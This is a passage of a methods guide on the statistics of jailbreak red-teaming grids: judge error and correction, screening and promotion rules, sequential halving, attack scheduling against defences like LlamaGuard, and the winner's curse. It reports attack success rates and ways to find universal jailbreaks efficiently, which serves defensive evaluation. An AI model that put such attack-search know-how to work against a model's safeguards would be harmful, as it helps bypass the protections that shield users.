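Changing the judge can change an attack success rate far more than sampling error does. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) gave four automated judges the same 596 responses, each already labelled by three people. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, was trained for this task, and the other three are small general models given a short instruction. Precision is the share of responses a judge marked as successful attacks that the human majority also called harmful. Recall is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge marked as successful attacks.

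| Judge | Responses judged harmful | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 45% | | |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 84% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 89% | 6% |

Gao did not tune the instructions, so better ones might have raised the recall of the three general models. But a team with one graphics card may well pick a judge of this kind. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, a cell where half the attacks truly succeed would show 0 successes in 20 trials about half the time.

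The choice of judge can also change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks twice, once by searching for refusal phrases and once with a language model as the judge. The attack labelled Low-resource languages ranked first under the phrase search, with 96.0%, and last under the model, with 2.7%. Many of the responses contained no refusal phrase but still did not answer the request.

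*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreements in Garak, a widely used open-source program that tests models for vulnerabilities. The study compared Garak's built-in judges, most of which apply fixed rules, with a language model judging the same responses. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those. The built-in judges agreed with a third judge 72% of the time, and the language model did so 89% of the time. The third judge had agreed with a human on 93% of 200 responses. A majority vote of three language models reached 88%, slightly below the best of the three alone.

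A judge's accuracy on one set of responses may not carry over to another. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had counted as attack successes. The labellers found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these responses. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, had agreed with Gao's human labels 90% of the time.

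The two results are compatible because Schwinn and colleagues left out every response that the first judge had scored as a failure, including plain refusals, which are the easiest to score. Their sample can therefore reveal false alarms but not missed successes, and the near-chance accuracy does not apply to a whole grid. That accuracy does show that a judge's good score on its own validation set is weak evidence of its accuracy on hard cases. Agreement between judges does not guarantee accuracy either, since the four judges were nearly unanimous and wrong on some requests.

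False alarms distort results most when a trial counts the best of many attempts, because each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm as well as of a real success. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that draws many responses per request had the highest raw ASR but the lowest after they adjusted for false alarms.

When comparing cells, the worst errors are those that differ between them. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time with or without a defence, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of failures as successes. If the judge correctly flags 90% of successes in the baseline but only 60% behind the defence, perhaps because the defence changes the style of the answers, the judged ASR falls from 47.5% to 32.5% even though the defence has no effect. Running more trials would make this false difference look more certain.

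### Correcting a judged rate with human labels

If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can work back to the true rate. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity (another name for recall) and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of true failures that it scores as failures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the judged rate $p$ that a true rate $\theta$ produces:

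$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge that decides whether two comments in reviews of scientific papers make the same point. The judge found 61 of 70 true matches and correctly rejected 91 of 94 other pairs, so $\theta=(p-0.032)/0.840$. With those error rates, a judged rate of 50% would become 56%, and 5% would become 2%. Any judged rate below 3.2% would become negative.

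The correction fails when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test the denominator is about 0.05, so an error of one point in the judged rate would become an error of about 19 points in the corrected one. When the judged rate is zero, no formula can recover the missed defects from the judge's verdicts alone. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no defects in an agent's conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23.

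Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the judged ASR by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but does not restore missed successes. Precision also falls as true successes become rarer, so a team can't measure it in an undefended baseline and reuse that value for a defended cell.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator has a related weakness. One set of human labels can serve several models only if the judge errs equally often on all of them, which the results of Schwinn and colleagues make doubtful. Prediction-powered inference, the method that Arawjo built into evalstats, avoids that assumption by using human labels from every condition. People label a random sample of the cell's trials, and their labels correct the judge's rate:

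$$\hat\theta=h+\lambda\,(j_{\text{rest}}-j_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $h$ is the human success rate in the labelled sample, and the two $j$ terms are the judge's success rates for the remaining trials and for that sample. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, comes from the data and is larger for a more accurate judge. Suppose people label 30 of a cell's 200 trials and find 7 successes (23%), while the judge found 10 (33%) in the same 30. In the other 170 trials the judge found 51 (30%). With $\lambda=1$, the corrected ASR is 23 + (30 − 33) = 20%.

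The corrected rate has a wider interval, because much of the information now comes from a small number of human labels. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human-labelled trials the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}.$$

$N_{\text{lab}}$ is the number of human labels, $N$ is the number of trials, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With 200 trials and $\rho^2=0.4$, the lowest value Arawjo considers worthwhile, 30 human labels are equivalent to 45. At a rate of 50%, the interval is then about 14 points either way, instead of the 7 calculated from all 200 trials. With $\rho^2=0.8$, the same 30 labels are equivalent to 94. If $\rho^2$ is below about 0.2, Arawjo advises dropping the judge and using the human labels alone.

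Model scores can need the correction even when they agree closely with human scores. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics. Their average score agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.66 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), which is usually called "substantial agreement". The raw scores showed a difference between topics that would arise by chance in about 2 of 10,000 studies if the topics did not really differ. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant. It was not significant in the full set of human scores either.

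Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, drawn at random, and a separate set of examples for tuning the judge. In the 288-cell example, that minimum comes to 1,200 labels for the 40 promoted cells, or 20 hours of work at one minute per label. The screening pass can't use the correction, because evalstats applies it only to 50 or more items.

Cells with very few successes need extra care. If the judge and the human agree on all 30 labelled trials, the software treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled sample, one false alarm and one missed success, and disclosing them.

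### Whether a success happens again

Even an accurate verdict on one response doesn't show that the attack would work again. In Rahman and Kim's main test, one wording succeeded in all 20 trials against GPT-4o and another in only 2, so a single success with each wouldn't have shown the difference between them.

Judges can also change their verdicts when they judge the same material again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that this happened at a rate of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

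Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much variation in a judge's verdicts affects the attack success rate (ASR). They tested 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, and counted a success only if the judge called the response harmful ten times out of ten. This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. With the judge at temperature zero, the ASR did not fall, so the drop came entirely from the judge, not the model under attack.

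A single verdict estimates how often the judge would call such responses harmful, provided the team does not pick out the successes afterwards. Monteuuis and colleagues go too far in concluding that single-verdict rates are biased upwards, because ten harmful verdicts in a row is a different and much stricter measure. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time meets that standard only 35% of the time. Parts of their study also used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moved the ASR by 10 points.

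To learn whether an attack itself is repeatable, a team has to generate new responses. This matters most for attacks that search for a working prompt, because the success that ended the search is a poor guide to how often the prompt will work again. The team needs fresh runs of that prompt before claiming that the attack works reliably.

### Choices that cost no extra computing

A team can reduce several of these errors without running more trials. Using more prompts and repeating each one less usually helps most. In the example, each screening cell should use 20 different prompts once each. The confirmatory run would ideally use 200 new prompts, but Beyer and colleagues note that common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500, many of them similar to each other. If only 100 suitable prompts are left, running each one twice still gives about as much information as 133 independent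 trials at $r=0.5$. Near-duplicate prompts produce correlated results, as repeats do, so it is better to remove them first.

The order of the runs matters too, because if a team finishes one cell before starting the next, any drift will look like a difference between the cells. The team should send the first prompt through every attack and defence, then the second prompt, and so on. A single GPU can usually hold only one large model at a time, so the team can load each model twice, on different days, and run half of its trials each time. This adds only loading time, and comparing the two halves gives a rough measure of drift.

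One judge should score every cell, with the same version, instruction and settings, at temperature zero. This prevents a change of judge from adding errors that vary between cells, although a single judge can still make such errors. If the team saves every response, it can draw the human-labelled sample later, or rescore the whole grid with a better judge without running the attacked models again. Rescoring is not enough where the judge's verdicts steered the attack, because the attack would have produced different responses with another judge.

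## The screening pass

The screening pass runs a few trials in every cell so the team can decide which cells should get many more. This takes less information than estimating a rate or testing a claim. An estimate is useful only if its interval is reasonably narrow, and a test requires a claim written down in advance and a known risk of error. A screen doesn't need to distinguish a true attack success rate of 60% from one of 80%, because the cell goes on to the confirmatory run either way. The quality of a screen depends on how often the team drops a cell that deserved more trials and how often it promotes one that did not.

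### Dropped attacks and promoted duds

Under the most lenient rule, a team promotes every cell with at least one success. It then drops an attack with true rate $\theta$ only if all $n$ trials fail, which happens with probability $(1-\theta)^n$:

| True rate | No success in 10 trials | In 20 trials | In 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

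In the 288-cell example, each additional ten trials per cell takes eight hours. The table assumes a different prompt for each trial, so a screen that repeated a few prompts would miss more than the table shows.

Dropping a working attack is usually a worse mistake than promoting a dud. A dud takes up 200 confirmatory trials, or 33 minutes, but those trials reveal the mistake. A dropped attack gets no more trials, so the mistake goes uncorrected and the defence appears to have stopped an attack that still works. An attack with a 10% success rate can still do harm, because someone who can make ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. Lenient screening has drawbacks when confirmatory places are limited, because each dud displaces another cell, and when attacks are slow, because a dud that needs three minutes per trial takes ten hours to test.

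In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) set a lower threshold for screening than for the final test. They tested 1,500 jailbreak variants to find "universal" ones, defined as those that succeed on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a domain of harm, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Each variant was first tried on eight requests per domain and needed four successes to advance. It was then tried on 24 new requests and again needed to succeed on half. Only variants that passed both stages were run on all 72. The first stage took 40 runs per variant and model across the five domains, instead of 360.

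The promotion threshold of 50% is well below the final bar of 75%. With eight trials, a variant with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of at least four successes, but only a 68% chance of at least six. Screening at the final bar would have dropped about a third of the variants whose true rate is exactly 75%.

Judge errors reduce this margin. Timm and colleagues' automated judge missed 24% of the real successes in a human-labelled sample. If it missed the same share for every variant, a variant with a true success rate of 75% would score about 58%, and its chance of being dropped in the first stage would rise from 3% to 21%. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted the jailbreaks their testing produced.

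They also estimated the cost of finding one universal jailbreak with screens of different sizes. For Grok 4.5, the median cost across the five domains was $925 without a screen, $122 with three trials per variant, $164 with eight and $323 with 30. Very small screens look best here because an attacker needs only one working jailbreak and can miss others. They are unsuitable for a team that wants to know every attack a defence fails to stop. The three-trial screen, which requires two successes, would drop 16% of variants with a true success rate of 75%.

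### Undefended baselines first

If an attack already fails without a defence, the defended cells can't show that the defence helps. Luo and Han had this problem in pilot runs on the strongest proprietary models, where attack success rates were near zero. A team can find these cases early by running the undefended baselines first. In the example, 20 trials in each of the 48 baselines take 2 hours and 40 minutes.

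If 18 baselines finish without a success, the team can skip the 90 defended cells that belong to them, which saves five hours. The results should list these cells as untestable with that attack, not as successes for the defence.

A single baseline that records no successes by chance removes five defended cells, so baselines should get more trials than other cells. A baseline with a true success rate of 10% has a 12% chance of no successes in 20 trials but only a 1.5% chance in 40. Doubling the trials in all 48 baselines takes another 2 hours and 40 minutes, about half the time the team saved.

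This order also exposes faults early. If an attack that is known to break a model scores zero on it, the likely cause is a wrong conversation template, a bug in the attack's code or a bad judge. Such a fault can overturn the results of an entire screen, so it is much better to find it after three hours than after the full 16.

Baselines are less useful for predicting which attacks will get through a defence. Luo and Han concede this weakness in their own procedure. If the team wants to know whether any attacks get through, it should run at least a random sample of the cells it set aside.

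### Four promotion rules

The promotion rule should depend on the claims the team wants to test. If the team is looking for attacks that survive a defence, it should promote cells with successes behind that defence. If it wants to show that a defence works, the most promising cells are those with many successes in the baseline and none behind the defence, which the first rule would drop. A team with both aims should reserve some confirmatory runs for each.

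The *any success* rule drops the fewest working attacks, but it doesn't limit the number of promotions. It also promotes every cell where the judge raises even one false alarm.

The team can promote a cell when *an interval bound passes a threshold*, for instance when the lower limit of its Wilson interval is above 5%. With 20 trials, that takes at least three successes. The rule can also use the upper limit, so that the team drops a cell only if its whole interval is below a rate they care about. With 20 trials, "promote if the upper limit is above 20%" is the same rule as "any success", because the upper limit is 16% after no successes and 24% after one. A rule written as a bound still makes sense if cells have different numbers of trials.

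Under a top-*k* rule, the team ranks the cells and promotes the first 40, or however many its budget allows. This fixes the size of the next stage in advance, but small samples produce many ties and unstable rankings. *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (2026) ranked 12 ways of training a small language model after five minutes on each of two machines. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.18. The configuration that came first after 12 hours had been tenth on one machine and eighth on the other, so a cut to the top six would have removed it on both. Configurations can improve at different speeds, which explains some of that change but not why the machines disagreed after the same five minutes. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) relied less on a single ranking. It reran all 16 screening conditions with new random seeds and took four conditions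 chosen in advance into the first of its longer runs.

A single ranking can also select only attacks on the weakest model. Luo and Han avoided a similar problem when they selected defences by how little each harmed ordinary answers. They grouped the candidates by the number of defences combined and kept the best four in each group. In an attack-defence grid, a quota for each model or defence would serve the same purpose.

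*A gap from the baseline.* The team promotes a cell if its success rate is, say, at least 30 points below that of its baseline. This rule suits claims that a defence works, but both rates are noisy. If the true rate is 50% with and without the defence, and each rate is measured with 20 trials, a gap of 30 points or more in the defence's favour still appears 4% of the time. These errors tend to occur together because all five defences are measured against the same baseline, and a baseline that is high by chance makes all five look more effective than they are.

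### Two rules applied to the example

After the baselines, 150 defended cells remain in the example. Suppose the attack's true rate is 1% in 105 of them, 10% in 30 and 40% in 15. The table shows how many cells a team would promote on average under two rules, with 20 trials per cell.

| True rate | Cells | Promoted after any success | Promoted if the Wilson lower limit is above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
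| 1% | 105 | 19 | 0 |
| 10% | 30 | 26 | 10 |
| 40% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 25 |

The "any success" rule promotes nearly all the attacks that work, but confirming its 60 defended cells and up to 30 baselines would take up to 50 hours, more than twice the 22 hours planned. The interval rule promotes 25 defended cells, which leaves room for 15 baselines, so it fits the plan if the promoted cells come from no more than 15 pairings of model and attack. However, it drops 20 of the 30 attacks with a true success rate of 10%.

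The choice of rule depends on which success rates matter. If a 10% success rate would be a serious finding, the team should promote after any success and accept fewer confirmatory trials per cell. Split across 90 cells, the planned 8,000 trials come to 89 each. If only frequent successes matter, the interval rule misses almost none of the relevant cells. Requiring two successes is a compromise that promotes about 35 cells, 18 of them with a true rate of 10%.

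### Retesting a sample of dropped cells

The true rates in a real grid are unknown, so the team can't calculate how many working attacks it has dropped. It can estimate the number by running new trials on a random sample of the dropped cells.

The screening data alone are a poor guide to this, because the dropped cells include those whose samples came out low by chance. In the example, cells with a true rate of 10% that fail the interval rule have an average observed rate of only 6%. This is the reverse of the winner's curse, which inflates the observed rates of promoted cells. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves a similar result for sequential halving, which drops the worst half of the candidates after each round. Under that method, the observed average of a candidate that does not win is, on average, lower than its true mean.

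Under the interval rule, the team drops 125 of the 150 cells. It might draw 40 of these and run 50 new trials in each. These 2,000 trials take five and a half hours. If 7 of the 40 cells contain a working attack, the estimate for all 125 dropped cells is about 22, with a 95% interval from 11 to 40. If none do, the upper bound is about nine by the rule of three.

Spreading the same 2,000 trials over ten cells, with 200 in each, would measure those ten more precisely but provide much less information about the other 115. Finding two working attacks among the ten would be consistent with anywhere from 7 to 64 among all 125. Fifty trials per cell are enough for screening. A cell with a true success rate of 10% has an 89% chance of producing at least three successes, compared with about 1% for a cell with a true rate of 1%.

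The team has to pick the cells for retesting at random. Retesting only the near misses would find more working attacks per hour, but the team could not generalise the result to the remaining cells.

### Subset selection and sequential halving

Testing every candidate with the same sample size and then making a single cut is simple, but it isn't always the most efficient use of a budget. Researchers who compare many simulated designs of, say, a factory or network often use subset selection. They keep every candidate whose result is within a set margin of the best result, and choose the margin so that the kept group includes the truly best candidate with a given probability, such as 95%.

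For eight attacks with 20 trials each, a normal approximation at rates near 50% gives a margin of seven successes. If the leading attack succeeds 14 times, the team keeps every attack with at least seven successes. Unlike a top-k cut, this rule keeps many candidates when the results are close and few when one attack is far ahead. The wide margin also shows that 20 trials give little information about how the attacks rank. The guarantee covers only the best attack, so the method may drop others that work.

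Sequential halving also looks for the best candidate, but over several rounds. As *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes it, the method tests all remaining candidates equally often in each round and then eliminates the worse half. *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation* (2024) gives the number of trials per candidate in a round as

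$$\left\lfloor \frac{T}{s\,\lceil \log_2 n\rceil}\right\rfloor,$$

where $T$ is the total budget, $n$ the number of candidates at the start and $s$ the number still in the contest. With eight attacks on one defended model and 240 trials, there are three rounds of 80 trials. In the first round each attack gets ten. If the attacks succeed 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 times, the first four go on. They get 20 trials each in the second round, and the last two get 40 each in the third. Both finalists end up with 70 trials, where an equal split would have given every attack 30.

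Removing half the candidates after every round is a good way to find the strongest attack against a particular defence, but it is unsuitable for listing all the attacks that work, because it discards half the candidates even if all of them succeed.

### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced subset of the possible combinations. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) studied five changes to a small language model, each either on or off. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations, chosen so that each change was on in half of them and the four on/off settings of each pair of changes appeared equally often. All 16 combinations therefore contribute to each comparison between the average result with a change on and the average with it off.

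In exchange, the design mixes up certain effects. In Sengupta's selection, the joint effect of two changes is indistinguishable from the joint effect of the other three. Repeating the runs reduces the noise but doesn't separate the two effects. Attributing a result to the pair requires assuming that the three-way effect is small.

The approach worked reasonably well there, as the largest gains were mostly additive and the largest measured interaction was about an eighth of the largest single effect. Clinical researchers use such designs to choose candidates for later trials. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes the ENACT experiment, which tested 32 of the 64 possible combinations of six changes to clinical audit feedback on 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff. The aim was to find the leading candidates for real-world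 evaluation, and the analysis identified which interactions it could not separate.

*System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* (Li, 2006) analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments for regularities such as hierarchy, the tendency of single factors to have larger effects than their interactions. But a regularity across many experiments may not hold in a particular one, and hierarchy seems to hold poorly in attack-defence grids.

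In Luo and Han's results, two attacks, Adaptive and DSN, have similar average success rates over six undefended models, at 59% and 55%. On Llama 2, however, Adaptive scores 2% and DSN 97%, while on Llama 3 Adaptive scores 100% and DSN 30%. A team that had left out some of these cells and predicted them from averages would have been badly wrong. Defences interact as well. Two defences that modify the prompt removed an average of 22% of attack success in one order and 31% in the other.

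In the 288-cell example, a half fraction would test 144 cells with 40 trials each, using the same total number of trials as the original screen. That is attractive if the team wants to know which defence helps most on average. But if the team is looking for the one attack that gets through an otherwise good defence, it is looking for an interaction, which may be in the untested half of the grid.

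### Budgeted attack scheduling

A team may also decide after each request which attacks to try next. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied this with 30 attacks on three models, and included three defences on one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each of 100 harmful requests, a scheduler ordered the attacks, and the test ran them in that order until one succeeded or five had failed.

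The simplest scheduler ranked the attacks by their success rates on 50 earlier requests. A second gave these rates to a language model, along with descriptions of the attacks and the target, and had it order the attacks for each request. A third used Thompson sampling, which keeps a Beta distribution for each attack's success rate, draws a random value from each distribution and tries the attacks in order of the draws. After each request, it updates the distributions with the results. The fourth combined the language model's ranking with feedback from earlier requests. The table shows the share of requests on which an attack succeeded within five attempts.

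| Defence on GPT-5.2 | Past success rates | With a language model's ranking | With Thompson sampling | With a language model's ranking and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 79% | 78% | 80% |
| Backtranslation | 62% | 67% | 62% | 67% |
| SmoothLLM | 51% | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| LlamaGuard | 19% | 28% | 25% | 35% |

The success rate fell from 77% to 19% under LlamaGuard partly because the filter blocks many attacks and partly because the ranking was outdated. A better order of the same attacks reached 35%. With this filter in place, the attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one that had ranked seventh became the best. This supports Luo and Han's worry about choosing attacks by their results on undefended models.

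Past results still helped a lot where conditions had not changed. On undefended GPT-5.2, trying attacks in random order succeeded on 19% of requests within five attempts, compared with 77% when trying them in order of past success. Thompson sampling without any past results reached 64%, so a team with a new set of attacks can make up much of the difference during testing.

Thompson sampling uses no extra tokens. On the undefended model, the language model's ranking used about three and a half times as many tokens as the attacks it was scheduling, although around 90% of its input came from a cache. But the order of the requests changed Thompson sampling's five-attempt success rate by 2 to 8 points, compared with 0 to 2 points for the combined scheduler.

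Unlike a grid, scheduling measures how easily someone with a limited number of attempts can break a given model and defence. Because scheduling stops at the first success and tries promising attacks more often, some cells get many trials and others almost none, and the cells with few trials may include attacks that work. A team could use scheduling to find weak points quickly, but equal samples are still better for comparing cells.

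### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

All these methods choose among attacks that the team already has. A fixed list can make a weak defence look strong, because a defence may block the published versions of an attack and still fail against a slightly different one. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) reports a 99% success rate within ten attempts on one Llama 2 model for an attacker that adapts to the model's responses, compared with about 2% for fixed prompts in an earlier study. In both cases, any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, so the figures probably overstate real harm, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

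Screening results also depend on which fixed attacks are used. Timm and colleagues built 1,000 of their variants by combining techniques at random, and an experienced tester assembled the other 500 from the same pool. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random variants and 77% of the expert's were universal in at least one domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Both sets revealed largely the same weaknesses in these models, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. A screen with mediocre attacks may therefore identify the right weaknesses but greatly understate how serious they are.

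Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but Timm and colleagues do not conclude that these models are secure. They left out attacks that search for a weakness by querying the target repeatedly, because running such a search for every variant would cost too much. They also note that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress on the most robust models. Their standard is therefore a minimum. A model that fails it lacks up-to-date protection, but passing does not guarantee that a model is secure.

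The same asymmetry applies to a small team's screen. A repeatable successful attack shows that a defence has a hole. If all eight attacks fail in all 20 trials, the team can report that these versions of the attacks, with this number of attempts, each probably succeed less than about 16% of the time, but it can't call the defence robust. To get closer to that claim, the team would do better to spend its spare hours on one adaptive attack against the most promising defence than on a ninth fixed attack across the whole grid.

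## The confirmatory run

The confirmatory run tests every promoted cell on new trials, 200 per cell in the 288-cell example. The screening success rates for these cells are misleading because the team used them to decide which cells to promote.

### The winner's curse

Suppose 40 cells all have a true attack success rate of 30%, and each gets 20 screening trials. The average cell will show six successes, but the highest of the 40 will show 10.6 on average, an observed rate of 53%. In about half of such screens, the highest cell will have 11 or more successes, and its 95% Wilson interval will lie entirely above the true rate. Because that cell is no weaker than the others, 200 new trials would most likely give a rate of about 30%.

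This is the winner's curse, the tendency of a result chosen for being extreme to overstate the true value. A high observed rate can come from a high true rate or from luck, and a team that picks the highest rates selects for both. The same bias occurs when a team promotes every cell above a threshold. If the threshold is at least three successes in 20 trials, the promoted cells with a true rate of 10% will have an average observed rate of 18%. Similarly, a defence chosen because few attacks succeeded against it in screening will tend to look stronger than it is.

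Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard model of this effect. If the true rates of $K$ candidates vary with standard deviation $s$, and independent sampling error has standard deviation $e$, the best-looking candidate overstates its true rate on average by

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.16 for 40. In the example, $s$ is zero and $e$ is about 10 points, which gives 22 points, close to the exact figure of 23. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best cell would overstate its rate by about 10 points after 20 trials and by about 1 point after 200. The curse is therefore worst in small screens of cells that hardly differ.

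The new trials should use new prompts. A promoted cell's screening result partly reflects luck in which 20 prompts it got, and rerunning those prompts at temperature zero would largely reproduce that luck.

### Evidence from prompt-improvement loops

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in a different setting, loops in which a language model improves a prompt. In each round, the model writes four new versions of an instruction for a task such as sorting questions into categories. The loop scores them on a small selection set, the same one for 20 rounds, and keeps the best version if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items that the loop never used.

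A dated plan fixed the design and five hypotheses before the confirmatory run, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight random seeds for each condition. When the selection set had 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the 600 held-out items. With a selection set of 256 items, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance in the fourth.

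Reusing the selection set made the overstatement worse. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round were 9 points too high on average, as the model predicted. After round ten, the measured gain over the starting instruction was almost 14 points too high. A team that keeps adjusting an attack on the same screening prompts should expect its overstatement to grow in a similar way.

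Some of the reported gains were not real. When a newer model started from an already good instruction, the average reported gains from loops with 16 items were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second.

One result seems to count against confirmation. Hu and Tang tested a rule that picked the best new instruction on one half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items, these loops ended 1.6 points below loops that accepted the best score, with a standard error of 1.2 points over 32 pairs of runs. In one combination they ended 6.4 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

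This is good evidence that a confirmation step doesn't automatically make a search find better prompts. It provides little evidence about whether confirmation makes reported rates more accurate, because the comparison measured the quality of the final instruction. Each half also had only eight items, too few to detect most real improvements. The loop reused both halves in every round, so the second half was new only in the first round.

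To report the gain, Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is sampling noise, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

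*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate method called SIREN. It freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of test items at random. In each split, one part sets each candidate's weight and the other scores the weighted result. SIREN averages these scores and calculates an interval that accounts for the selection step. The result describes how well a rule for choosing candidates performs on new data, not how well one particular winner does. The method therefore suits a claim about whichever attack a screen ranks highest, but running new trials is simpler for a claim about a named cell.

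### What to fix in advance

New data remove the winner's curse only if the team does not select again afterwards. With 40 retested cells, several possible judges and a few ways to handle failed runs, someone can usually find an analysis that supports a favourite claim. The team should therefore write down the following before the first confirmatory trial:

- each claim, including its direction and the smallest difference that would matter
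- the cells that each claim compares
- the number of trials per cell, and any rule for stopping early
- the judge's version, instructions, settings and success threshold, and the code that extracts its score
- what happens to crashed runs, empty answers and responses the judge won't score
- the interval method, the test and any correction for the number of claims.

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend using separate evaluations to guide an attack and to report its final result. An attack that searches for responses a particular judge will label harmful may exploit that judge's mistakes, and scoring it with the same judge would count those mistakes as successes.

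The rule for unscored responses can shift results considerably. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards, and its judge refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. Under the main attack, 28 of the unscored responses came from the 300 undefended attempts and none from the 300 attempts against the most effective safeguard, a guard model that blocked almost everything. Counting unscored responses as failed attacks would have lowered the undefended success rate from 74% to 66% but left the rate against the guard model at 3%. A second judge rated 167 of the 240 unscored responses harmful.

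Preregistration means recording such a plan before collecting data, and can be as simple as saving a file in a version-control system. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) did this before each confirmatory stage, with the hypotheses, thresholds, samples and exclusion rules in a configuration file. It then reported several hypotheses as not confirmed. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also computed a digital fingerprint of the plan, the prompts and the code, so that any later change would be detectable. It did not deposit the plan in a public registry. A private record is better than none, but outsiders have to trust its date.

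People planning a confirmatory run after a screen already have some idea of the likely result. This is acceptable as long as the data for the test are new. For example, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) states that its third study was planned after the first two had revealed the pattern it would test. That study kept its replication and test items sealed until the plan was frozen.

A team should also report where it departed from its plan. Hu and Tang disclose that they wrote their analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. Tests the team thinks of later are still worth running if it labels them as exploratory, as *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) does for the additions to its repeated grid of guards.

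### A frozen attacker on new data

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a confirmatory run can change a finding. The study tested ways for small firms to disguise confidential prices and costs in prompts, and measured how often an attacker could estimate a firm's profit margin to within 5 percentage points. All the firms were synthetic, so the true margins were known. The main question was how much the attacker gained from linking 16 prompts by the same firm.

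Li and colleagues had evaluated their attacker on the test firms several times during development, so they might have unintentionally tuned it to those firms. They therefore froze the attacker, generated a new set of firms and tested it on 60 of them. Almost all the gains held up. The exception was one disguise at the noisiest of its three settings, where the gain shrank from 8.3 points to 4.4 and the new 95% interval ran from −3.3 to 12.2.

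A later test on all 250 original firms gave a gain of 6.1 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 9.5. Those firms include the ones behind the first estimate, so the result is not independent evidence. Together, the results suggest a real gain that is probably smaller than it first appeared. The new firms came from the same generator as the old ones, so testing on them could reveal overfitting to a sample of firms but not to the way the generator builds them.

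The same study set a success criterion for attackers that use a language model to read the text around the numbers. Such an attacker had to do better than the standard one with both language models tested. It did so with only one model, on one of two measures, and Li and colleagues report that the criterion was not met.

### How many trials each cell needs

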